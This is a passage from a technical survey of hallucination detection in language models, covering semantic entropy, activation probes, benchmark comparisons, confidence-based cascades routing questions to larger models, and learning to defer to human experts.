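Chakrabarti explains this by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a larger model. At the first fabrication, the smaller model's uncertainty rises, and so does the spread of its disagreements with the larger model. The uncertainty then falls halfway back to normal within one token, while the spread takes about four tokens to do the same. He correctly argues that a detector based only on the smaller model's probabilities cannot measure this disagreement. Such a detector could still pick up other signs of the same errors.

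The experiment compares fabrications only with other fabrications, so it does not show how well semantic entropy separates true claims from false ones in these responses. How he computed the entropy may also account for part of the drop. For each claim, he took 25 fresh responses to the original prompt and sorted them by whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a false detail appears in only one response, most of the others neither entail nor contradict it, so the entropy is close to zero even though they don't support the claim. The question-based method for biographies reduces this problem by making every sample address the same point.

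### Asking a different model

Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If one model answers "Sydney" ten times and another answers "Canberra" ten times, each set of ten answers has an entropy of 0, but the 20 answers together have an entropy of 0.69.

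Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, pool answers in this way and call the result consortium entropy. They formed teams from 15 open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested them on 11 sets of multiple-choice or maths questions. Each team split about 40 samples per question equally among its members, and the most common answer became the team's answer. For comparison, each member also answered alone, using as many samples as the whole team.

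The table covers 586 teams whose members were all fairly strong and close in ability.

| Compared with | Average change in AUROC | Teams that did better |
|---|---|---|
| The team's best member | +1.8% | 92% |
| Its median member | +5.6% | 100% |
| Its worst member | +18.8% | 100% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. The gain over the best member is small, but a developer often doesn't know which model will be best on a new task. The AUROCs cover slightly different answers, since each team and each single model was judged on its own majority answer. The questions had answers that a program could match exactly, so the experiment didn't test whether pooling works with free text, where models may also differ in style and level of detail.

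Teams can do worse if some members are weak. When Till and colleagues allowed weak models as long as team members were similar in ability, 68% of teams had a better AUROC than their best member. Weak models disagree more often with correct answers, which raises the entropy of those answers and makes them look less reliable. Pooling can still save money, because some of the samples come from cheaper models.

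Tan and colleagues instead had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its output with that of a probe on the first model. For self-consistent errors, AUROCs rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. Part of the gain came from using a more knowledgeable model. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the 7-billion-parameter version, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. But a second model can help even if it is smaller than the first, as adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

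Pooling answers works less well if the models make the same mistakes. Till and colleagues acknowledge that several models that learned the same false claim can outvote one that answers correctly. They also cite evidence that stronger models' mistakes increasingly overlap, although in their own experiments stronger models gained more from working in teams. On the 9.6% of questions where Llama consistently repeated Qwen's error, pooling their answers would still give an entropy of about zero.

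## Detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activations

Measuring semantic entropy requires generating about ten extra answers to every question. Another approach uses less computation by checking the model's internal activations for signs of hallucination while it generates a single answer.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Most activation-based detectors use these hidden states, so only people who can run the model themselves can use these detectors.

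### How to train a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers have the model answer a large set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. For each answer they save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. They then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that an answer is wrong:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b is then added, and σ converts the total into a probability. If hidden states had only two numbers, a state of (2, −1) with weights (0.5, 1) and a constant of 0.4 would give a total of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60.

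Fitting means choosing the weights and constant that best predict the marks. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole network to produce P(IK). Scoring a new answer then takes one such sum, using numbers the model computes anyway.

### Semantic entropy probes

Marking thousands of answers is expensive, and the marks can be wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy rather than correctness, which removes the need for an answer key. For each training question, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely token, and saved a hidden state. They then drew ten samples, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low, using the cut-off that made the values within each group most alike. The trained probe estimates the probability of high entropy from a single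 answer, so it needs the ten samples only during training.

The researchers tested Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 models on four sets of factual questions. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well using the last token of the question, so a system could decline a question before generating an answer.

Kossen and colleagues also compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which they trained on answers marked right or wrong. When training and test questions came from the same set, the two were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. The difference in average AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the accuracy probe to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probe had a higher AUROC for every model,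 by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 for Llama 2 7B, and between 0.022 and 0.079 for the 70-billion-parameter models.

Sampling still worked better, but it took roughly ten times as much compute. In the paper's charts, the probes came close to semantic entropy and to a version of P(True) that also draws samples, but did not match them on new question sets.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so it may be easier to find in hidden states than correctness, which depends on the outside world. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts that work only on the training questions, such as recognising a subject the model is bad at. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors when the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. An accuracy probe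 can catch some of these.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A single score for a whole answer is of little use when the only error in a five-paragraph reply is an invented court case. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token as the model produces it. The probes detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies particular tokens, while a claim can be spread over a sentence.

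To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers, including biographies and discussions of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence. It labeled an entity as hallucinated if it found the entity unsupported or found too little information about it. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, this procedure caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

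Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". Training therefore increasingly rewards the probe for scoring at least one token high in a false entity and every token low in a true one. The entity's score is the highest of its token scores.

Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network's layers. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows the share of hallucinations the LoRA probe caught at a cut-off where it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

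| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Caught by LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. Results on long answers were similar for four smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The probes' advantage was less consistent outside long answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.938 on TriviaQA and the linear probe scored 0.918. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so developers still need to label long text, which is costly.

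False alarms remain a problem, especially when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a long answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them invented. With the LongFact figures, the LoRA probe would flag about 14 of the invented entities and 8 of the true ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. If only 5 entities were invented, it would flag about 4 of them and 9 or 10 true ones. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found a similar effect with a different detector. That detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations found, was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time.

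Obeso and colleagues also used their probe to make Llama-3.3-70B abstain on SimpleQA whenever a token's score crossed a cut-off. Accuracy rose on the questions the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for production use. The probe also isn't designed to catch errors that link real entities wrongly, such as crediting a real scientist with a real prize she never won.

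Later detectors have kept the token-level approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends, and another to judge it. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels from large models such as GPT-5 for both training and testing, so its scores measure agreement with other models, which may be wrong.

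### Which detectors do best?

Researchers usually test a new detector on their own choice of models and questions, which makes published figures hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four Llama and Qwen models across 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the comparison excludes abstentions.

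On average, detectors that use activations were hardly better than those that use token probabilities, leading by at most 0.013 on three of the models and trailing slightly on Llama-3.2-3B. But individual methods varied widely. Two probes, SAPLMA and MIND, averaged about 0.75 over the four models, ahead of every other detector. CCS and ICR Probe, which also use activations, averaged about 0.59. The best method that doesn't use activations, asking the model to judge its own answer, scored 0.70.

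The next table gives AUROCs for five detectors on Llama-3.2-3B. This version of SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between samples, and perplexity measures how improbable the generated tokens were, based on the probabilities the model assigned to them.

| Task | MIND | SAPLMA | Self-judgment | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
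| Summaries | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Code | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Tool use | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The probes are far ahead on tool use, where the model must write a correct call to another program, but behind on summaries, code and multilingual reading. The ranking also depends on the model. On each of the other three models, an activation-based detector was best on summaries. Some differences may be due to chance. One of the two code datasets had only 33 test answers, and MIND's 95% confidence interval on it ran from 0.45 to 0.87.

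The methods differ more clearly in speed. In a timing test on up to 100 examples per dataset, perplexity and SAPLMA took less than 5 seconds, while most methods based on sampling took more than 430 seconds.

The comparison favours trained probes, because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset. They did not test whether the probes work on new datasets. They also used the test answers to decide whether a high score should count as a sign of hallucination, which keeps every AUROC at 0.5 or above and makes weak detectors look better than they are. Semantic entropy averaged 0.60, but they computed it from five samples instead of ten. The benchmark's "SEP" was trained on hallucination labels, so its results don't apply to the original semantic entropy probes.

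Rankings of detection methods can differ greatly between papers. *ICR Probe* (2025) reported that its method beat SAPLMA even on unseen datasets, with an AUROC of at least 0.66. In OpenHalDet, the same method trailed SAPLMA by 0.14 to 0.17 on all four models.

### Outside the training data

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on LLaMA-2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, a dataset of responses based on supplied material. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on other RAGTruth answers. On the question set SQuAD, its AUROC fell to 0.51, and SAPLMA's was only 0.55.

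Even the 0.80 was misleading, because RAGTruth mixes three tasks with different hallucination rates. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every text written from structured data, and no others, scored 0.71 without looking at what the text says, about the same as SAPLMA and a semantic entropy probe. The structured data was in JSON, a distinctive format that a probe could recognise perfectly from the activations. Within single tasks, the linear probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69.

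*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found that neither its new method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred reliably among three question-answering datasets.

Kossen and colleagues had better results on new datasets, perhaps because all four of their question sets asked for brief factual answers from memory. But Dubanowska and colleagues found near-chance performance even when transferring between two similar datasets, SQuAD and the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

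### What does a probe detect?

As with P(IK), a probe may respond to the kind of question rather than to whether the model can answer it. Kossen and colleagues suspected this happened on BioASQ, their only dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so they tend to have low entropy, and a probe could do well just by detecting the format.

Changing the information given to the model while keeping the question the same can separate the two explanations. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probabilities of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell. Its training data included no prompts with passages, so it can't have learned to associate passages with low entropy. This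 is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the question's topic or format.

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models, then had each model read answers written by the others. The probes' AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers, so most of the signal can be found without the activations of the model that wrote the text. The reading model's knowledge still seems to matter, because all the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may contain true facts that a smaller model never learned.

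Developers can use probes to check text from a closed commercial model by running the text through an open model and probing the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* uses this approach on RAGTruth, where the open model can compare each response with its source material. It did not test probes on the activations of the models that wrote the responses, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by probing a different model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the approach to individual words and phrases.

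A probe that detects whether a model is using knowledge may not detect whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, which can lead it to make a correct statement about where he studied or a false one about where he was born. They had LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual statements, then blocked the models' access to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on an association with the name.

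For LLaMA, detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when separating correct answers from errors that lacked a strong association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors were driven by one. Part of this gap follows from the sorting, which selects errors that the model produces in much the same way as correct answers. But a detector that tracked truth would still have distinguished those errors from correct answers. Training the model to refuse was similarly limited, as it learned to refuse 82% of the errors without a strong association but only 33% of those with one.

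Probes are worst at detecting errors driven by associations. These errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, which users are likely to ask about.

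## Passing hard questions from a small model to a larger one

If an answer is probably wrong, a developer can do more than flag it. A better model can try the question. A system called a cascade does this in four steps:

1. A small, cheap model answers the question.
2. A program computes a confidence estimate for that answer.
3. If the estimate is above a cut-off, the program returns the answer to the user.
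4. If not, the program escalates the question to a larger model and returns that model's answer instead.

Only the small model has to supply a confidence estimate, so the large one can be a commercial model that doesn't return token probabilities.

A router, by contrast, picks a model before any answer is generated, so no answer is thrown away. The cost of a cascade includes every model it calls, as *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out. Suppose a small-model answer costs 1 unit and a large-model answer costs 10. A cascade that escalates 30% of questions costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per question on average. A router that sends the same 30% straight to the large model costs 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 units. For the extra 0.3 units, the cascade can base its decision on an actual answer, while the router has only the question. P(IK) could serve as a router's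 signal because it needs only the question. RouteLLM, a published router, instead learns from human preference data.

The best-known early cascade is FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Its models came from a pool of 12 commercial ones, which in March 2023 cost between $0.20 and $30 for 10 million input tokens. A small separate model read each question and answer and scored how likely the answer was to be correct.

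FrugalGPT was tested on predicting the direction of the gold price from news headlines. It learned to send each headline first to a cheap model, GPT-J, and to accept the answer if a trained scorer rated it above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything, and accuracy was 1.5% higher, partly because the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. With other settings, FrugalGPT matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. These savings depend on 2023 prices and on having marked answers from the same task to train the scorer.

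### Self-REF: a model that marks its own answers

In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) train the small model itself to produce the score, using a method called Self-REF. The small model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers add a special "confident" token after each correct answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, then fine-tune the model on the results. They don't train it to generate the text of the wrong answers, so it learns to mark such answers as doubtful without learning to repeat them.

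After training, the confidence estimate is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of the "confident" and "unconfident" tokens. If the model gives "confident" a probability of 0.6 and "unconfident" 0.2, the estimate is 0.75. This is similar to P(True), but the model has learned the judgment in training, and the estimate takes only one extra token.

Chuang and colleagues paired each of two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with the larger Llama3-70B. The questions came from MMLU, OpenbookQA (science questions that need several steps of reasoning), GSM8K and MedQA (medical board exams). The table shows the share of questions each small model had to pass to Llama3-70B for the pair to be about as accurate as Llama3-70B alone.

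| Dataset | Llama 8B, Self-REF | Llama 8B, token probabilities after fine-tuning | Llama 8B, stated confidence | Mistral 7B, Self-REF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| OpenbookQA | 49% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 70% | 92% | 75% |
| MedQA | 40% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

Self-REF needed the fewest escalations on every dataset, though its lead on GSM8K was small. At best, it halved the average time per token compared with using the 70B model for everything, not counting the time to send data between machines.

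The small model had an advantage here because the researchers fine-tuned it on each task and did not fine-tune the 70B model. Fine-tuning may have taught the small model facts that the large one lacked. The second column is the fairest comparison for the confidence signal because the model in that column was also fine-tuned.

Self-REF worked less well on a dataset it had not trained on. After training on OpenbookQA, the Llama cascade had to pass 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model, compared with 39% after training on MMLU. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, which describes Mistral's result (75% compared with 70%) much better than Llama's.

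They also tested whether a model could use the same score to decide when to reject every option. They removed the correct option from half of the MMLU and OpenbookQA questions, the kind of change that had badly hurt the performance of the models Kadavath and colleagues tested. Self-REF separated these questions from the unchanged ones better than the other methods at every cut-off, even though it had not been trained on such questions.

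The Llama model was confident in a wrong answer about the number of clock cycles a processor needed, and had low confidence in a correct answer about Henry VIII's Act of Supremacy.

Good calibration did not guarantee good routing. On GSM8K, ordinary token probabilities had an ECE of 0.027, but the cascade using them still had to pass 90% of questions to the larger model. The paper's calibration figures for Self-REF on GSM8K, an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400, are also hard to interpret, because perfectly calibrated confidence can't have a Brier score above 0.25. The paper may define one of these measures in a nonstandard way.

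### UCCI: from token margins to error probabilities

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) puts calibration first. It starts with the margin at each token, which is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely. It averages the margins over the answer and subtracts the result from 1 to get an uncertainty score. For example, margins of 0.85, 0.30 and 0.95 average 0.70, so the uncertainty is 0.30.

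UCCI converts this number into a probability of error using isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never fall as uncertainty rises. If about 22% of past answers with an uncertainty near 0.30 were wrong, a new answer with that uncertainty gets an error probability of 0.22. UCCI then uses a separate set of queries to pick the cut-off that meets an accuracy target at the lowest cost.

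Kotte tested UCCI on 75,000 labelled production queries from a company's photo management system. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture from short searches. The small model had 4 billion parameters and took 47 milliseconds per query, and the large one had 12 billion and took 142. Their F1 scores, which fall with both wrong and missed details, were 0.847 and 0.932 respectively. The test was offline, so it doesn't show how UCCI would perform in live use.

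Kotte reports that, at an F1 score of 0.91, UCCI cut costs by 31% compared with using the large model for every query. The ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03. It was measured on the same 22,500 queries used to fit the steps, but with that many queries, reusing them probably makes little difference.

The cost saving is more doubtful. Kotte's formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, even though the small model has already answered it. The reported cost of 2.08, in units of one small-model answer, implies that UCCI escalated about 53% of queries. Including both models' costs raises the total to about 2.6, compared with 3.02 for the large model alone, so the saving shrinks from 31% to about 13%. Sending a random 74% of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one would give roughly the same F1 score at a cost of about 2.5. With these two models, the cascade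 would therefore do no better than random routing. It would be cheaper than random routing if the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, at about 6.3 compared with 7.7.

Kotte credits the calibration step for most of UCCI's value. But that step uses isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of two queries, so apart from ties it doesn't change which queries the cascade escalates at a given rate. UCCI also finds its cut-off by searching for one that meets an accuracy target, which doesn't require probabilities.

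A cascade also can't always rely on token probabilities. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that correct and wrong answers from the small models it tested had the same near-zero average token entropy, so no entropy cut-off could separate them.

### When the large model is wrong too

Self-REF and UCCI are both meant to predict whether the small model is wrong, but a cascade gains accuracy only if the large model then answers correctly. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), researchers at Cisco, measured the gap between these two conditions in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*.

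The experiment used two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and a simplified form of semantic entropy measured how much the final answers differed. The next table, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shows how often each model was right.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
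|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The small model was wrong on 62.8% of the problems, but the large model could fix fewer than a third of those errors. A perfect router would escalate only the fixable errors, 20% of the problems, and reach the same accuracy as a perfect error detector that escalated all 62.8%. On another 8.8% of the problems, escalation would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

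Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but it identified the problems where a larger model would help with an AUROC of only 0.734. The small model's answers may vary just as much whether or not a larger model could solve the problem.

Even so, entropy was a useful signal. When the cascade passed the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model, it got 52.8% right, compared with 43.5% when it passed on the same number at random. It also beat the large model alone (48.4%), because it kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems that the large model would have got wrong.

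Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) derive the best possible rule in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*. A system with a limited number of escalations should spend them on the questions with the largest

gain = P(large model is right) − P(small model's answer is right).

Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of answering one question correctly and a 50% chance on another, while a large model's chances are 35% and 95%. The small model is more likely to get the first question wrong, but passing the second to the large model raises the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

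Noorani and colleagues estimate this gain without an answer key. They take the chance that the large model disagrees with the small model's answer and subtract the chance that two answers from the large model disagree with each other. If the small model answers "Sydney" and the large model answers "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" once, the estimated gain is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72. If the large model spreads its answers evenly over ten cities, including the small model's choice, the estimated gain is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. Routing is meant to avoid calling the large model on every question, so they train a predictor of these disagreements in advance.

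On three benchmarks, escalating questions based on the disagreement score gave higher accuracy than using the small model's true chance of being right, estimated from a very large number of samples, whenever the system could escalate no more than 40% of questions. The method relies on the large model being a good stand-in for the truth. If the large model keeps repeating a misconception and the small model is right, the score will favor escalation.

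### Confidence that only tracks difficulty

A signal that reflects how hard a question is for every model will tend to escalate questions that the large model also gets wrong. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the effect as a formula. For two models, the accuracy gained over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

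Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. A₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the large model's answers. The second term is a loss that grows as the small model's confidence better predicts which questions the large model can answer.

In the Cisco test, a₁ was 0.372, a₂ was 0.484, A₁ was 0.871 and A₂ was 0.639. The formula gives 0.087 − 0.035 = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. This agrees with the average of the gains the Cisco team measured at different escalation rates. The overlap in difficulty reduced the cascade's gain by about 3.5 points.

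Bouchard also simulated confidence scores that all had an AUROC of 0.90 for the current model's answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, escalating by these scores beat random escalation by an average of 3.9 points when the scores reflected only the model's own correctness, but did 1.1 points worse on average when they mostly reflected difficulty shared with other models. The AUROC alone would not show a developer which kind of score they had.

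The Cisco team guards against this by comparing every signal with a simple measure of difficulty. For GSM8K, they counted the lines of calculation in the reference solution. This count predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649, far below the 0.871 of semantic entropy. It predicted whether escalation would help with an AUROC of 0.522, barely better than chance, because both models solve the easy problems and fail the hardest, so escalation helps most on those of medium difficulty.

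On synthetic arithmetic, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, and the team at first accepted this as a success. They reversed that conclusion after comparing it with the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which gave AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. A program can compute this product from the question without running a model, so the ten samples added nothing useful.

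Even a perfect router would have been only 2.1 points more accurate than the large model on these problems. The team recommends checking this margin before running a full experiment. The check makes sense when the aim is higher accuracy, but a cascade can still be worthwhile if it only matches the large model's accuracy for less money.

They dropped PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, partly because this margin was zero. In a preliminary sample, the large model got 28% right and the small model 12%, and the small model was never right when the large one was wrong. Escalating just the 16% of questions that only the large model got right would have matched its accuracy. For the 72% that neither model could answer, a system should look up the facts instead of calling a larger model.

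### When sampling costs more than it saves

Semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, including those the cascade never escalates. Let an answer from the small model cost 1 unit and one from the large model g units. With k samples per question and a share r of questions escalated, the cascade costs k + rg per question. Using the large model for everything costs g. The cascade is cheaper if

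k + rg < g, or g > k/(1 − r).

If the small model samples ten answers to every question and passes 10% of questions to the large model, routing saves money only when the large model costs more than 10/0.9, or 11.1, times as much per answer as the small one. That threshold rises to 14.3 times when 30% of questions are passed on, and to about 23 times at 56%, the share that worked best on GSM8K.

The larger Gemma model has about 12 times as many parameters as the smaller one. If compute is proportional to size and one small-model answer takes one unit, the best cascade used 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, 39% more than calling the large model every time. The comparison with random escalation doesn't reflect this extra compute, because the Cisco team counts the small-model samples as part of both methods. Random escalation needs no confidence estimate, so it could use just one small-model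 answer.

Drawing fewer samples solved much of the problem. The table shows some of the settings the team tried on GSM8K. The large model alone cost 12 units and answered 48.4% of the questions correctly.

| Samples | Signal | Escalated | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Entropy and token probabilities | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | Entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Entropy and token probabilities | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
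| 10 | Entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |

Semantic entropy detected errors as well with five samples as with ten. The best of these settings saved 18%, based on parameter counts, which are only a rough guide to what a model costs to run.

The Cisco team also tried looking up similar questions that both models had already answered. This cut the cost to 6.8 units but was much worse at detecting the small model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.607. Preparing the 150 stored questions cost 3,300 units, so the method would become cheaper than the large model only after about 635 questions.

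Self-REF and UCCI need only one answer, so k is 1 and the condition is much easier to meet. At UCCI's escalation rate, the cascade saves money compared with the large model alone once the large model costs a little over twice as much as the small one. But as the coin-toss comparison showed, a cascade can save money even if its confidence estimates aren't worth using.

### How many models to use

Bouchard tested whether trying several cheap models before an expensive one works better than a two-model cascade, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine escalation scores. For the same budget, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

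Better confidence estimates could make a third model useful. In the simulations with an AUROC of 0.90 and no added signal from shared difficulty, adding one helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. The real scores in Bouchard's two-model cascades had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.80.

The same approach can work inside a single model that can switch reasoning on and off. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* The model answers directly and reasons at length only if its confidence is low. This reduced the use of reasoning by 25% to 30% without lowering accuracy, but the best confidence signal varied by model. For GPT-OSS-20B, token probabilities worked well, but P(True) was often worse than choosing at random when to reason. P(True) was the best signal for Qwen3-32B, and no signal consistently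 beat random choice for Qwen3-8B.

### Routers in commercial products

Companies have published little about how their routers decide. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described a ChatGPT router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on data such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. The description doesn't mention the fast model's confidence in an answer, but the router's judgment of complexity could draw on an internal signal similar to P(IK).

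By contrast, Dou (2026) writes in *Conformal Cascade* that production cascades use a confidence threshold, and Kotte writes that most deployed routers use uncalibrated confidence scores. Both are general statements by researchers outside the industry, so they are weak evidence about any particular product.

People can manipulate confidence scores so that questions go to the larger model needlessly, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Forced Deferral* (2026). A company that relies on these scores also has to consider users who want the expensive model for every question.

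## Passing uncertain cases to human experts

The last step of a cascade can also be a person, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer. Experts have limited time, so a developer has to choose which cases to send them. Experts also make mistakes, and not always on the same cases as the model. As with passing a case to a larger model, the choice should depend on both the confidence in the first answer and how likely the expert is to get that case right.

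### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, turned this idea into a training method called learning to defer. Their model either makes a prediction or outputs "PASS", which hands the case to a decision-maker outside the developer's control. An older approach, rejection learning, charges the model a fixed penalty for every pass. Madras and colleagues replaced the penalty with the expert's own loss, a number for how wrong the expert's decision was:

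system loss = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × model's lossᵢ + sᵢ × expert's lossᵢ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes on case i and 0 if it makes a prediction. Minimising this sum trains the model to pass on the cases where the expert would do better. Madras and colleagues prove that, with suitable penalties, the two approaches are equivalent if the expert's loss is the same on every case. Someone who passes on cases purely because the model's confidence is low therefore treats the expert as equally good on every case.

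Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A doctor may be even worse at those cases. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a non-pigmented case and the doctor 50%, while for an ordinary mole the chances are 80% and 95%. If the doctor has time for only one of the two, a rule based on the model's confidence would pass on the non-pigmented case, lowering the chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points. Passing on the ordinary mole would raise it by 15.

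Learning to defer needs a record of how experts decided past cases whose true outcomes are known. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, since these tend to follow common patterns. Real records were hard to obtain, so they tested the method on three kinds of simulated decision-maker: one that was accurate because it had extra information, one that was strongly biased, and one that was unreliable for some groups of people. Learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. However, the researchers had chosen how the simulated experts erred, and a real expert's mistakes may be harder to predict.

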